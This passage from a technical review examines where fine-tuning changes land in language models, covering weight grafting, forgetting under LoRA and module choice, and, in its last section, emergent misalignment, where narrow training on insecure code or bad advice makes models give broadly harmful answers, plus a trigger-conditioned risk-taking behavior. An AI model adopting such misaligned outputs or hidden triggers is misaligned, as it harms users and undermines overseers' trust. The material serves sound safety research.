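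The steering results are weaker evidence about how far an edit's effects spread, because a detector switches the map on only for prompts close to the edited one. The method's generalization of 93% and specificity of 87% therefore depend partly on how well the detector works. Both models are also old, and Cao and colleagues made each edit separately.

### Copying fine-tuned weights back

Most of this evidence comes from ROME and similar editors, which change only weights chosen in advance. Ordinary fine-tuning can store a new fact anywhere in the model, and *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction* (Nief, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) investigated where the fact ends up.

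Copying activations from the fine-tuned model into the original one doesn't answer this well. An activation at layer 20 contains what the first 19 layers have added, so copying it brings along all their work. Nief and colleagues copy weights instead, and can do so for one component $c$ and one token position $t$ at a time:

$$\tilde\theta_c(t) = \begin{cases}\theta_c^{\text{fine-tuned}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 1\\ \theta_c^{\text{original}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 0\end{cases}$$

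In a method called dynamic weight grafting, a model can use fine-tuned weights while it processes an actor's name and the original weights for the rest of the sentence. The copied component receives its input from the mixed model, so it contributes only its own computation.

They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B and versions of Llama 3 and Gemma on invented film credits, such as the two stars of a made-up movie. Then they gave the models the first actor's name and the start of a sentence, and checked whether the second actor's name was among the five most likely next tokens.

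Nief and colleagues recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned models' performance by using fine-tuned weights at just two places in the prompt, the first actor's name and the last token. When they used fine-tuned weights everywhere except at those two places, accuracy fell to nearly zero.

In some cases, using the fine-tuned weights in one place was enough. Gemma still gave the right actor 53% of the time with them only at the last token, and GPT-2 XL did so 28% of the time with them only at the first actor's name. So the models had learned the new credits in two ways. They could add the information to the actor's representation for later layers to use, or recall it at the end of the prompt from a representation that didn't contain it.

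A language model that learns "A starred with B" generally can't name A when given B. Nief and colleagues used this weakness to find out which components are involved in recalling facts. They trained one model on both directions and another on only one, so both learned the task but only the first learned the reversed facts. Then they copied components from the first model into the second at the last token.

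In Gemma and Llama, copying the attention output projection and the MLPs in the last quarter of the layers recovered most of the missing answers. The query, key and value matrices made little difference. Leaving out the output projection cut accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama. The up and down projections within the MLP each helped, but good results required both.

This limits how far the ROME findings carry over to fine-tuning. The weights changed by a ROME edit act at the subject, before the answer forms, whereas some of the weights changed by fine-tuning act where the model produces the answer. Correcting a fine-tuned fact only at the subject might leave those later changes in place. The presence of changes at both points may also explain why generalization in the 160-run sweep of Llama-3-8B recovered somewhat in the later layers after its early peak.

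Each route on its own became weaker when Nief and colleagues trained more gently and mixed in ordinary web text and film reviews. The training procedure and data therefore affect where a new fact ends up, even when every weight is free to change. The facts were synthetic, the prompts were simple, and the test was generous because it counted any of the top five tokens as correct. The results show which fine-tuned weights are enough to produce a new fact, but Nief and colleagues didn't test whether training only those weights would have taught the model that fact.

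## Teaching new skills: which weights to train and what is forgotten

Researchers test fact edits for damage to answers about similar subjects. Teaching a model a skill such as counting takes thousands of examples and can damage performance on unrelated tasks, so forgetting on held-out tasks is the natural measure of how far the change spreads.

### Five skills in sequence

Zhu and colleagues taught multimodal models five skills one after another: identifying birds, counting objects, answering questions about medical images, reading text in photographs and telling the time from a clock face. Each dataset has its own answer format, such as a letter for the birds, a whole number for the counts, and hours and minutes for the clocks. They trained the models on each dataset once, using 107,910 examples in all.

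The gain on a new skill is the improvement in that skill right after training on it, averaged over the five. The held-out change compares the final model with the original on eight general benchmarks. These are the results for LLaVA-OneVision, in percentage points, averaged over three orders of the skills:

| Weights trained | Number, in billions | Gain on the new skill | Held-out change |
|---|---|---|---|
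| Whole model | 8.0 | +29.9 | −27.4 |
| Whole language model | 6.5 or more | +31.8 | −23.3 |
| MLP | 5.7 | +31.1 | −15.7 |
| MLP: gate and up only | 3.8 | +30.5 | −2.1 |
| Self-attention | 0.82 | +24.9 | −0.6 |
| Self-attention: query, key and value only | 0.46 | +14.9 | +0.2 |
| Vision encoder | 0.40 | +9.6 | −10.8 |
| Projector | 0.02 | +2.3 | −1.3 |

The two MLP rows are the easiest to compare because the models learned almost equally well. Freezing the down projection reduced the gain by 0.6 points and cut the held-out loss from 15.7 points to 2.1. Training with the down projection frozen can still change the output a lot, but ordinary fine-tuning evidently didn't. The down projection in later layers may therefore be a poor place to teach skills, even though it is a good place to edit facts.

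When only self-attention was trained, the model forgot even less but also learned less. When Zhu and colleagues also froze the attention output projection, the gain on new skills fell by another 10 points, so much of the learning depended on changing what attention outputs as well as which tokens it attends to.

Learning new skills also made the models worse at the ones they had learned earlier. By the end of the sequence, models with a fully trained MLP had lost 19.5 points on those earlier skills, compared with 4.2 points when only the gate and up projections were trained. Training only the gate and up projections therefore gave the best final result over all five skills, 27.1 points above the original model, compared with 15.5 for the full MLP.

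How much a model forgot also depended on what it was learning. In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues trained the whole language model on one skill at a time. Training on birds improved that skill by 40.0 points without lowering held-out performance. Training on counting improved that skill by 16.3 points but lowered held-out performance by 7.7, and training on clocks lowered held-out performance by 4.6. Two of the three sequences ended with counting or clocks, so the large losses in the table partly reflect which skill came last.

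### A bias towards numbers

Zhu and colleagues suspected that much of the forgetting was a habit of answering in the format of the latest task. To test this, they asked models that were learning to count for ordinary captions of 100 images, and measured how close each model came to writing a number at each position:

$$\text{number bias} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{I \in \mathcal{B}} \frac{1}{|\hat y|}\sum_{j=1}^{|\hat y|} \max_{v \in C}\; p(v \mid \hat y_{<j}, I)$$

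Here $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of images, $\hat y$ is the model's caption for image $I$, and $C$ is a list of 38 number tokens such as "7" and "three". At each position in the caption, the measure takes the probability of the most likely token in $C$, whether or not the model writes that token.

Training the MLP or the whole language model raised the bias sharply, while training self-attention left it near its original level. After 1,000 steps, both the MLP-trained and the attention-trained model could count, but the MLP-trained model had begun to caption pictures with sentences like "There are 2 photos in the photo". The attention-trained model still wrote detailed descriptions.

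Across training steps and methods, the rank correlation between number bias and held-out forgetting was 0.84. This is weaker evidence than it looks. The points come from five training runs, and both quantities tend to grow during a run, so almost any measure of drift would correlate with forgetting.

Two interventions give better support. The first is freezing the down projection, which Zhu and colleagues tried because their explanation predicted that it would help. The second leaves the whole MLP trainable and changes the loss:

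$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\tau^2\, \mathrm{KL}\!\left(\mathrm{softmax}(z_{\text{old}}/\tau)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(z_{\text{new}}/\tau)\right)$$

The added term penalizes differences between the new model's token scores, $z_{\text{new}}$, and those of the model before the current stage, $z_{\text{old}}$. The constant $\tau$ softens the two models' token distributions, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The term uses only the new task's data. With it, the model learned to count, the number bias barely rose, and held-out performance was maintained. Training the same MLP weights can therefore cause a lot of forgetting or very little, depending on the loss.

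Some of the lost performance also came back without any practice on the held-out tasks. In one sequence, training the whole model to count lowered its average held-out score from 76% to 63%, and training it on medical questions next raised the score to 74%. In another sequence, the score recovered when the model was trained on birds after counting. Medical questions can't have retaught the model to read charts and documents, so most of that ability must have survived the counting stage. The new answer format probably weakened the tendency to answer with numbers that the model had picked up from counting. But later stages caused new losses, and training the whole model still lowered the score by 27.4 points on average by the end.

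### Two other model families

Zhu and colleagues repeated one of the sequences on LLaVA-NeXT, which uses an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL:

| Weights trained | LLaVA-NeXT: gain | LLaVA-NeXT: held-out | Qwen2.5-VL: gain | Qwen2.5-VL: held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole language model | +36.2 | −35.9 | +16.8 | −24.6 |
| MLP | +34.9 | −16.3 | +17.7 | −10.9 |
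| MLP: gate and up only | +28.0 | −8.7 | +16.8 | −4.6 |
| Self-attention | +28.3 | −7.7 | +16.1 | +0.6 |
| Vision encoder and projector | +0.1 | −13.4 | +12.1 | −6.2 |

Self-attention has the smallest loss in both model families. The strongest result in its favor is in Qwen2.5-VL, where it also learned nearly as much as any other part.

The case is weaker on LLaVA-NeXT. A loss of 7.7 points is about an eighth of the original held-out score of 59.9. Freezing the down projection halved the forgetting but also reduced the gain by 6.9 points, and training the full MLP gave the best overall score on the five new skills. Training attention and training only the gate and up projections produced equal learning and almost equal forgetting, while training the full MLP produced more of both. Within its language model, the amount learned might explain the results as well as the type of module does.

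### Whether attention-only adapters learn enough

Zhu and colleagues updated the model's original matrices in these experiments. Many people instead fine-tune language models by training LoRA adapters, and must choose which matrices to attach them to. The original choice was to attach them to attention alone. If those adapters learn less than others, that could partly explain why they appear to cause less forgetting.

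In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained adapters for Llama-2-7B on a large set of programming exercises. They placed the adapters on attention, on the MLPs or on both, at ranks of 16, 64 and 256, and tested the models by having them write short Python programs. Adapters on attention alone did worse than adapters on the MLPs or on both. Most of the benefit of adapting both came from the MLPs.

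At the same rank, though, attention adapters in this model have about 28% fewer weights than MLP adapters. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study from the AI company Thinking Machines, compared adapters with nearly the same number of weights. On Llama-3.1-8B, attention adapters of rank 256 have 0.25 billion weights and MLP adapters of rank 128 have 0.24 billion. The attention adapters still learned less, even though the researchers searched for the best learning rate for each setting. Adding attention adapters to MLP adapters brought no benefit. Attention adapters also did worse in a model with many expert MLPs, in training on a small reasoning dataset, and in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

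Thinking Machines suggest an explanation based on how one training example affects the prediction of another. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the log-probability of token $i$ with respect to the trainable weights. A small step of size $\eta$ that makes token $i$ more likely changes the log-probability of token $j$ by about $\eta K(i,j)$, where

$$K(i,j) = g_i \cdot g_j = \sum_{W} g_i^{(W)} \cdot g_j^{(W)}$$

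and the sum runs over the trained matrices $W$. The matrices with the most weights usually contribute the most, and in a language model those are in the MLPs. Adapters on every matrix approximately preserve the whole sum. Attention-only adapters miss the MLPs' share however high their rank.

The same formula applies when token $j$ comes from an unrelated task. Leaving the MLPs out of training should then weaken its unwanted effects as well as the wanted ones, as Zhu and colleagues saw in LLaVA-OneVision. However, Thinking Machines measured only learning, and the approximation holds only for small amounts of fine-tuning.

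Biderman and colleagues did measure forgetting, but with adapters on every attention and MLP matrix. After four passes through the programming exercises, the results were as follows:

| Form of update | Programs that work | Average on three held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 35.8% | 65.2% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 41.7% | 63.2% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 49.8% | 63.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 47.0% | 51.2% |

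The rank-256 adapters learned slightly more than full fine-tuning and forgot far less, so the form of the update can matter even when its location is much the same. But the two methods forgot about equally after 16 passes through a set of mathematics problems, with held-out averages of 56.7% for rank-256 adapters and 55.9% for full fine-tuning. Longer training also increased forgetting. With rank-256 adapters on the programming exercises, the held-out average fell from 65.5% after one pass to 51.7% after 16.

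### Attention adapters in hybrid models

Some recent language models replace much of their attention with recurrent modules, which keep a running summary of the text instead of comparing each position with every earlier one. *Where Should LoRA Go?* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) compares adapter placements in two small models of this kind. Qwen3.5-0.8B has recurrent modules in 18 layers and attention in the other six. Falcon-H1-0.5B runs both side by side in every layer.

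They trained rank-16 adapters on 2,000 examples of grade-school mathematics, programming or general chat. This is how well Qwen then solved mathematics problems:

| Adapters on | Trained weights, in millions | After mathematics | After programming | After chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 0 | 29.7% | 29.7% | 29.7% |
| Attention | 1.1 | 39.8% | 18.4% | 25.8% |
| Recurrent modules | 4.4 | 14.8% | 10.2% | 24.2% |
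| MLP | 5.3 | 38.3% | 20.3% | 14.5% |
| Attention and MLP | 6.4 | 14.8% | 9.8% | 13.7% |
| Recurrent modules and MLP | 9.7 | 20.3% | 22.7% | 16.4% |
| Everything | 10.8 | 37.5% | 7.8% | 14.1% |

The model learned the most mathematics with attention adapters and kept the most of it after chat training. Borobia and colleagues conclude that attention adapters protect best against forgetting, but two other placements did slightly better after training on programming. Falcon also learned the most with attention adapters. After training on programming, its mathematics score rose by 0.8 points with attention adapters and fell by 2.3 with adapters everywhere. Chat training improved Falcon's mathematics score, so it did not test forgetting on that benchmark.

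These differences are hard to interpret. Borobia and colleagues ran each setting once and used 128 to 256 mathematics problems, so a score near 30% has a margin of error of about six to eight points. Qwen's score dropped from 39.8% and 38.3% to 14.8% when it had both attention and MLP adapters, which is well outside that margin, but adapting everything brought the score back to 37.5%. No simple explanation based on where the adapters are placed predicts this pattern.

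Qwen's scores on three multiple-choice benchmarks barely changed in the same runs. The mathematics test requires the model to write out its answer, so a change in answer format could have caused some of the collapse, as in the counting experiments. Borobia and colleagues didn't test this.

The attention adapters were also the smallest in each model, about a fifth the size of the MLP adapters in Qwen. Their size could explain why training them caused less forgetting, though not why it led to more learning. All placements used the same learning rate, which may have suited the attention adapters best. The architecture could also explain the contrast with Thinking Machines' results, since the attention modules in Qwen3.5-0.8B are interspersed with recurrent ones and make up only 4.4% of the model.

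### Choosing modules and heads

Given such mixed results, the best type of module to adapt may depend on the model and task. In *PLoP*, Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2025) propose a way to choose. Their method measures the length of a module's output for real inputs from the task and for random inputs of the same size. It puts adapters on the types of module where the ratio of the first length to the second is lowest.

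The idea comes from what training does to a matrix $W$ with $n$ rows. Suppose the optimizer moves every weight by a fixed amount $\alpha$ against the sign of its gradient, a simplified version of Adam. One step on an input $z$ changes the output to $Wz - \alpha\|z\|_1 s$, where $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute entries of $z$, and $s$ holds the signs of the gradient at the output. The squared length becomes

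$$\|W_{\text{new}}z\|^2 = \|Wz\|^2 + \alpha^2 n\|z\|_1^2 - 2\alpha\|z\|_1\,(Wz \cdot s)$$

Early in training, $Wz$ and $s$ are almost unrelated, so the last term is small and the output grows longer. Long outputs for a task's inputs suggest that the matrix has already learned from similar inputs, and a low score marks a module with more left to learn. Hayou and colleagues report that, in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, their choice of modules matched or beat the usual attention-only and MLP-only placements. They compared task performance, so their results don't show whether modules with low scores are also safer to change.

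Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LoFiT*, choose individual attention heads. They first train a scaling factor for every head's output, with a penalty that favors small factors, and select the heads whose factors end up largest. Then they discard the factors and train one vector $v$ for each selected head, which the model adds to the head's output $z$:

$$z \leftarrow z + v$$

In Llama 2-7B, 32 of the 1,024 heads are selected, so only 4,096 numbers are trained. The update has no input direction, so its immediate effect is the same at every position of every text. By the arithmetic for a single matrix, this is as broad as an update can be.

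Yin and colleagues compared ways of choosing which heads to train, using at most 500 examples per task. Averaged over three models and three tests of truthfulness and reasoning, accuracy was 38.5% before training, 69.4% after training randomly chosen heads and 73.4% after training the selected ones. Training random heads produced nearly nine tenths of the gain, similar to what Wang and Veitch found when they edited truthfulness at random heads. Selection still helped, most clearly on truthfulness in Llama 2-7B, where the score was 58.1% with selected heads and 46.6% with random ones.

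Yin and colleagues also report that their method matches LoRA while training 20 to 200 times fewer parameters, and that it outperforms LoRA on tasks outside the training domain. If so, an update that acts on every input can still do little harm, presumably because the vectors are small or because later layers use them only in some contexts.

### The number of trained weights

In most language models, attention has far fewer weights than the MLPs, and training fewer weights allows a smaller total change, as with ESD-x and ESD-u in image generators. The low forgetting from training only attention might therefore have nothing to do with what attention does.

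Forgetting in LLaVA-OneVision didn't consistently increase with the number of weights trained. The vision encoder has half as many weights as self-attention, but training it lowered held-out performance by 10.8 points, compared with 0.6 for self-attention, even though Zhu and colleagues used a lower learning rate for the encoder. The gate and up projections have more than four times as many weights as self-attention, but training them lowered performance by only 1.5 points more. Adding the down projection increased the number of weights by half and the forgetting more than sevenfold. Even an update as small as a rank-one adapter can cause broad misbehavior.

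Evidence for the importance of size comes from Pandey (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*. Pandey trained BERT-base, a 12-layer text classifier, on four language tasks in sequence and measured how far accuracy on each earlier task fell. In one experiment, more and more of the model stayed frozen:

| Weights left trainable, besides the classifier | Share frozen | Average forgetting |
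|---|---|---|
| Last two layers | 86.5% | 14.8% |
| Last layer | 93.0% | 13.2% |
| Last layer without its attention | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| None | 99.5% | 3.1% |
| LoRA adapters in all layers | 99.7% | 2.6% |

Forgetting fell sharply once about 95% of the weights were frozen. Pandey takes this as a sign that a mostly frozen model keeps a stable set of features that later tasks can share, whatever the form of the update.

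But the step that crosses 95% also changes the location, because it freezes the last layer's attention and leaves the MLP trainable. If location explains the result, it suggests that training attention is harmful, the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues found. Perhaps the harm comes from training attention and the MLP together. In LLaVA-OneVision, training the whole language model caused a loss 7.6 points larger than training the MLPs did, although training attention alone caused almost none. Training only the last layer's attention in BERT would help separate these explanations.

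A more serious problem is that the models with few trainable weights may have forgotten little because they had learned little. In Pandey's main experiment, full fine-tuning forgot 19.9 points on average and LoRA 0.6, but full fine-tuning still had higher final accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%. Adding back what each model had lost gives an average accuracy right after training of about 79% for full fine-tuning and 60% for LoRA. A model that always chose the more common answer would also score about 60% on these four tasks. Pandey used the same learning rate for both methods, while Biderman and colleagues and Thinking Machines found that LoRA works best at roughly ten times the rate for full fine-tuning.

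The freezing experiment could have the same flaw, because its results include forgetting but not the accuracy that each setting reached. An average can also hide a large loss on one task. When Pandey extended the LoRA sequence to six tasks, average forgetting was 5.6%, but accuracy on detecting paraphrases fell by more than 35 points.

### Equal numbers of weights

A direct way to control for size is to train the same number of weights and vary only which ones. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this inside LoRA adapters in *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting*. They compared training randomly chosen entries with the common rule of training the entries that have the largest gradients on a small sample of data.

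They first had to correct a flaw in the usual comparison. An adapter adds $\alpha BA$ to a frozen matrix, and $B$ starts at zero. With $W$ for the combined matrix,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A} = \alpha B^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = 0 \quad \text{when } B = 0$$

Selecting entries by gradient before training therefore never picks any from $A$, while random selection normally picks from both matrices. Sun and colleagues applied both rules only to $B$, using each to select 10% of its entries, or 1,651,508.

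They then trained Qwen2.5-3B on programming, medicine, law, mathematics and creative writing in turn. By the end, the loss on the first four tasks had risen by an average of 0.294 when they trained random entries and 0.449 when they trained entries chosen by gradient. Training random entries caused less forgetting in all seven runs, and in all four runs on another model, Phi-2.

The number of trained weights can't explain this gap, but the amount learned might explain part of it. Training entries chosen by gradient fitted every task better at first than training random entries, so there was more to forget. But by the end of the sequence, it gave a higher loss on the earlier tasks in six of the seven runs, by 0.081 on average.

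The seven-out-of-seven result is narrower than it looks. About 80% of the difference came from the medical task, and reversing the order of the tasks changed forgetting more than the choice of entries did. On the two tasks where Sun and colleagues could compare accuracy, the difference in forgetting was 0.94 points, with a 95% interval from −2.91 to 4.80, so we can't tell from accuracy which rule is better.

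The experiment also provides more evidence about individual entries than about types of module. More than half of the entries chosen by the gradient rule were in output and up projections. But when Sun and colleagues spread an equal number of entries evenly across the modules, forgetting in three of four runs was closer to that of the gradient rule than to that of the random one. This concentration may therefore not explain why forgetting differs between the two rules, although differences between sessions make the control hard to interpret.

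One plausible cause is that entries with large gradients strongly influence the model's output. Sun and colleagues computed the gradients on general instructions, so their rule tended to pick entries that matter for many kinds of text. Using gradients from the training domains instead changed 42% of the selected entries but led to about the same amount of forgetting.

Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, treat influential entries in the opposite way. They train whole adapters but add a penalty to the loss, which in its simplest form is

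$$\lambda \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \mu_i)^2$$

where $\theta_i$ is an adapter weight, $\mu_i$ is its starting value and $F_i$ is its squared gradient on data that stands in for the model's original training. The larger the gradient, the more the penalty holds the weight in place. When Sliwa and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model for mathematics, this gave a better balance between learning and forgetting than methods that ignore these gradients, and raising $\lambda$ shifted the balance towards keeping old abilities. Like the extra loss term that Zhu and colleagues tried on the MLPs, it reduces forgetting without moving the update to other modules.

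## Narrow training that changes behavior broadly

Training fewer weights often reduced forgetting in those experiments, but even a small update can change a model's behavior broadly. The clearest example is emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behavior that appears after training on harmful examples from one narrow domain. Training a single adapter in a single layer can be enough to cause it.

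### Insecure code and harmful advice

Betley, Tan and colleagues first reported the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned language models on 6,000 ordinary coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw the answer didn't mention. Then they asked the models eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. Another language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

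In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) give the rates of misaligned answers from Betley and colleagues' work as roughly 20% for GPT-4o and 4.7% for the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Betley and colleagues had trained the Qwen model with rank-32 adapters on all its linear layers. These answers included misogyny and a wish to destroy humanity. Training on secure code didn't have this effect. The misaligned models could still refuse openly harmful requests, so they hadn't simply lost their safety training.

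In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports instead of code. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning on these texts misaligned Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and that training a single rank-one adapter could too.

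### One adapter in one layer

Turner and colleagues placed their rank-one adapter on the down projection of an MLP. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, such an adapter has about 19,000 trainable parameters, roughly one for every 800,000 weights in the model.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment on that model with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice. Misalignment rose sharply whether they trained a single rank-one adapter or rank-32 adapters on all the usual modules. As in the earlier work, they multiplied the rank-one adapter's output by 256, so an update with very few trainable numbers isn't necessarily a small change to the model.

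The effect also depends on which layer is trained. In *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget*, Pepe and Tipirneni (2025) trained adapters on insecure code, each in a single layer of the 64-layer Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Misalignment was strong after training layer 21 or 41, moderate after layer 31 and almost absent after layer 51. Rank-32 adapters generally had a stronger effect than rank-4 ones. Every adapter also made the model less coherent, especially at layer 21, where it sometimes answered ordinary questions with code. Some of the low alignment scores therefore came from garbled answers, although Pepe and Tipirneni checked by hand that other low-scoring answers were truly misaligned.

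### The same vector on every input

The proposed explanation is that a small adapter can add nearly the same vector to the model's activations whatever the input. Take a rank-one adapter with scale $s$, input direction $a$ and output direction $u$. If $\mu$ is the average input at that location, the change it makes has two parts:

$$s(a \cdot x)\,u = s(a \cdot \mu)\,u + s\big(a \cdot (x - \mu)\big)\,u$$

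The first part is the same for every input, and only the second depends on what the text is about. If training gives $a$ a large overlap with the average input, the first part dominates and the adapter acts like a constant added at every position, so its effect is general even though the adapter is tiny. To confine the effect to medical questions at that layer, $a$ would have to respond to medical features and have almost no overlap with other inputs.

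Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in harmless behaviors in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. In one task, they trained Gemma 3 12B to choose the riskier of two options in many scenarios, without labeling either option as risky. The model could then describe itself as a risk-taker. A rank-64 adapter on the down projection of the MLP at the best layer worked about as well as adapters on every MLP.

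Wang and colleagues compared the vectors that the adapter added on a training example with those it added on an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The vectors nearly always lay along the same line. This has to be true of a rank-one adapter, but a rank-64 adapter could have added vectors in many directions, so training must have favored the simpler solution. The comparison ignores length and sign, so it doesn't show that the adapter added the same amount everywhere. When they trained a single vector instead of an adapter, the model generalized as well or better.

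A constant vector can still cause behavior that depends on the prompt. In another task, the model had to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Always adding the same vector at the last token made it do this almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. Wang and colleagues think the vector changes what the last token attends to, so that later layers detect the trigger if it's there. In two other tasks, they added the vector only at a codename, such as "City 12345" for a real city. The effect was then tied to that name, much like an edit to one token's embedding.

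The account explains emergent misalignment less fully. Pepe and Tipirneni averaged the vectors that their single-layer adapters added on an unrelated task, then added the average to the original model. This produced misaligned answers only after they multiplied the vectors by 20 to 150, and the model was less coherent than after adapter training. At layer 51, the vectors were very similar across tokens, yet adding their average caused no misalignment. A consistent vector is added on every input, but its effect depends on how later layers process it.

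### How much of the direction is shared

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, found similar misalignment directions in separately fine-tuned models. They could suppress misalignment in one model by intervening on a direction taken from another. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports that weight updates from different harmful tasks were also similar and shared a low-dimensional subspace. If several kinds of harmful training move a model the same way, that would help explain why the topic of the training examples does so little to limit the resulting misalignment.

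Drake and Eberstadt found less overlap. They compared directions from insecure code and from medical, financial and sports advice in Qwen2.5-32B, after rescaling the activations to reduce the weight of directions common to all text. The cosine similarity was 0.27 between code and medicine and between 0.03 and 0.12 for the other five pairs. Rescaling lowered the similarity between finance and sports from 0.57 to 0.04. Some of the similarity in other studies may also come from directions common to all text.

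In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction derived from that model cut misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%. Removing a random direction or the direction from insecure code did not reduce them. Adding the code direction to a model that shared only its pretraining with the model the direction came from produced 2.8% misaligned answers, compared with 1.1% for random directions. One direction evidently accounts for part of the behavior, but about half of the medical model's misaligned answers remained after its direction was removed.

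### When a smaller update spreads further

Drake and Eberstadt also trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with adapters of different ranks. This is close to a direct test of whether smaller updates have narrower effects, since the data stayed the same and the adapters were always on all the linear layers:

| Adapter rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only | Insecure code |
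|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

The smallest adapters caused the most misalignment. In a separate comparison, 3.4% of answers were misaligned with rank-32 adapters and 0.3% with full fine-tuning. Models trained at higher ranks answered more questions with code, which can't count as misaligned prose, but the middle column shows that this doesn't explain the trend.

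Their explanation is that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training strengthens a misaligned "persona" that the model already has, whereas full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the skill separately. They found that pushing the original model's activations towards the persona direction reduced its loss on insecure code, while the same push made almost no difference after full fine-tuning. But in the original model, the push also reduced the loss on secure code by about 70% as much, so most of the benefit wasn't specific to insecure code. The low-rank models also wrote little insecure code, which makes it harder to argue that they used the persona to learn the task.

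The trend doesn't hold in general. Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had misalignment rates of about 2% or less at every rank. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (Cundy, 2025) tested 18 ranks from 2 to 512 on the coding version of the 32-billion-parameter model, with three runs each. Misalignment was low at the smallest ranks, peaked around rank 50 and then fell. The position of the peak is uncertain because the rates were around 2% and most of the effect came from two questions. Still, neither this result nor the stronger effect of Pepe and Tipirneni's rank-32 adapters supports a rule that lower rank means more misalignment.

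Changing the training data can also reverse the result for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice instead of insecure code made about 22% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers misaligned, and 24% of the 7-billion-parameter model's. Other researchers have misaligned GPT-4o by full fine-tuning it on insecure code, so full fine-tuning on that dataset isn't safe for every model either.

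Drake and Eberstadt tried to separate the effect of the update's size from that of its rank by adding a penalty $\lambda\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$ to full fine-tuning on insecure code, where $\theta_0$ denotes the original weights. As they raised $\lambda$, the rate of insecure code fell from 9.9% to zero, while broad misalignment stayed at or below 1.1%. Shrinking the update therefore didn't make full fine-tuning behave like a low-rank adapter. We can't tell from this test whether a smaller update would have limited the spread, because there was hardly any misalignment to begin with, but we could if it were repeated with medical advice.

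### Training only the narrow behavior

*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), by several of the researchers behind the rank-one adapter, examines whether a model can learn to give bad medical advice while staying aligned on everything else. The training objective penalizes changes in the model's predictions on other topics. Zhu and colleagues used a similar penalty to reduce forgetting, but their penalty needed only data from the new task.

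The model could learn the narrow behavior when training included the penalty, but training on the same advice at the same location without the penalty produced general misalignment. This is the closest available test of whether one location can support both a narrow and a broad change, and it shows that one location can.

The researchers then compared the two solutions to see why training normally finds the general one. The general solution reached a lower loss on the training data and was more stable, in that perturbing it raised the loss less. One possible reason comes from the arithmetic of a rank-one adapter. A general change can use the large component that all inputs share, while a narrow change also has to detect the topic and have no effect on other inputs. Training on the medical data doesn't favor limiting the change in this way, because every example is medical.

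In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also tried to avoid the general solution, with similar results. They varied the learning schedule but found no strong runs that fitted the training data equally well and stayed better aligned on other questions.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalizes the model for strengthening a fixed set of internal features linked to misalignment. Across six training domains, this reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% without hurting performance on the narrow task. But when training continued long enough, the misalignment returned, apparently through other features or layers, so blocking one set of features can delay broad misalignment without preventing it.

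Subtracting the misaligned direction during training can increase misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted it from the activations of a 7-billion-parameter model throughout full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, and misalignment rose from 24% to 50% on average over three runs. Subtracting random directions never raised it. Training had apparently compensated for the subtraction. But when they removed the corresponding direction while training adapters on insecure code, misalignment in coherent prose was 2.0%, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction. The two tests differed in model size, training method and data, so it's hard to say which difference mattered.

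Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, changed the weights before training instead. They first fine-tuned a model on one kind of harmful advice and collected its responses. For each weight $W_{ij}$ they then computed

$$I_{ij} = W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on those responses. A strongly negative score means that setting the weight to zero should make the responses less likely. They zeroed a small set of such weights, leaving out any that were important for harmless text, and then fine-tuned the pruned model.

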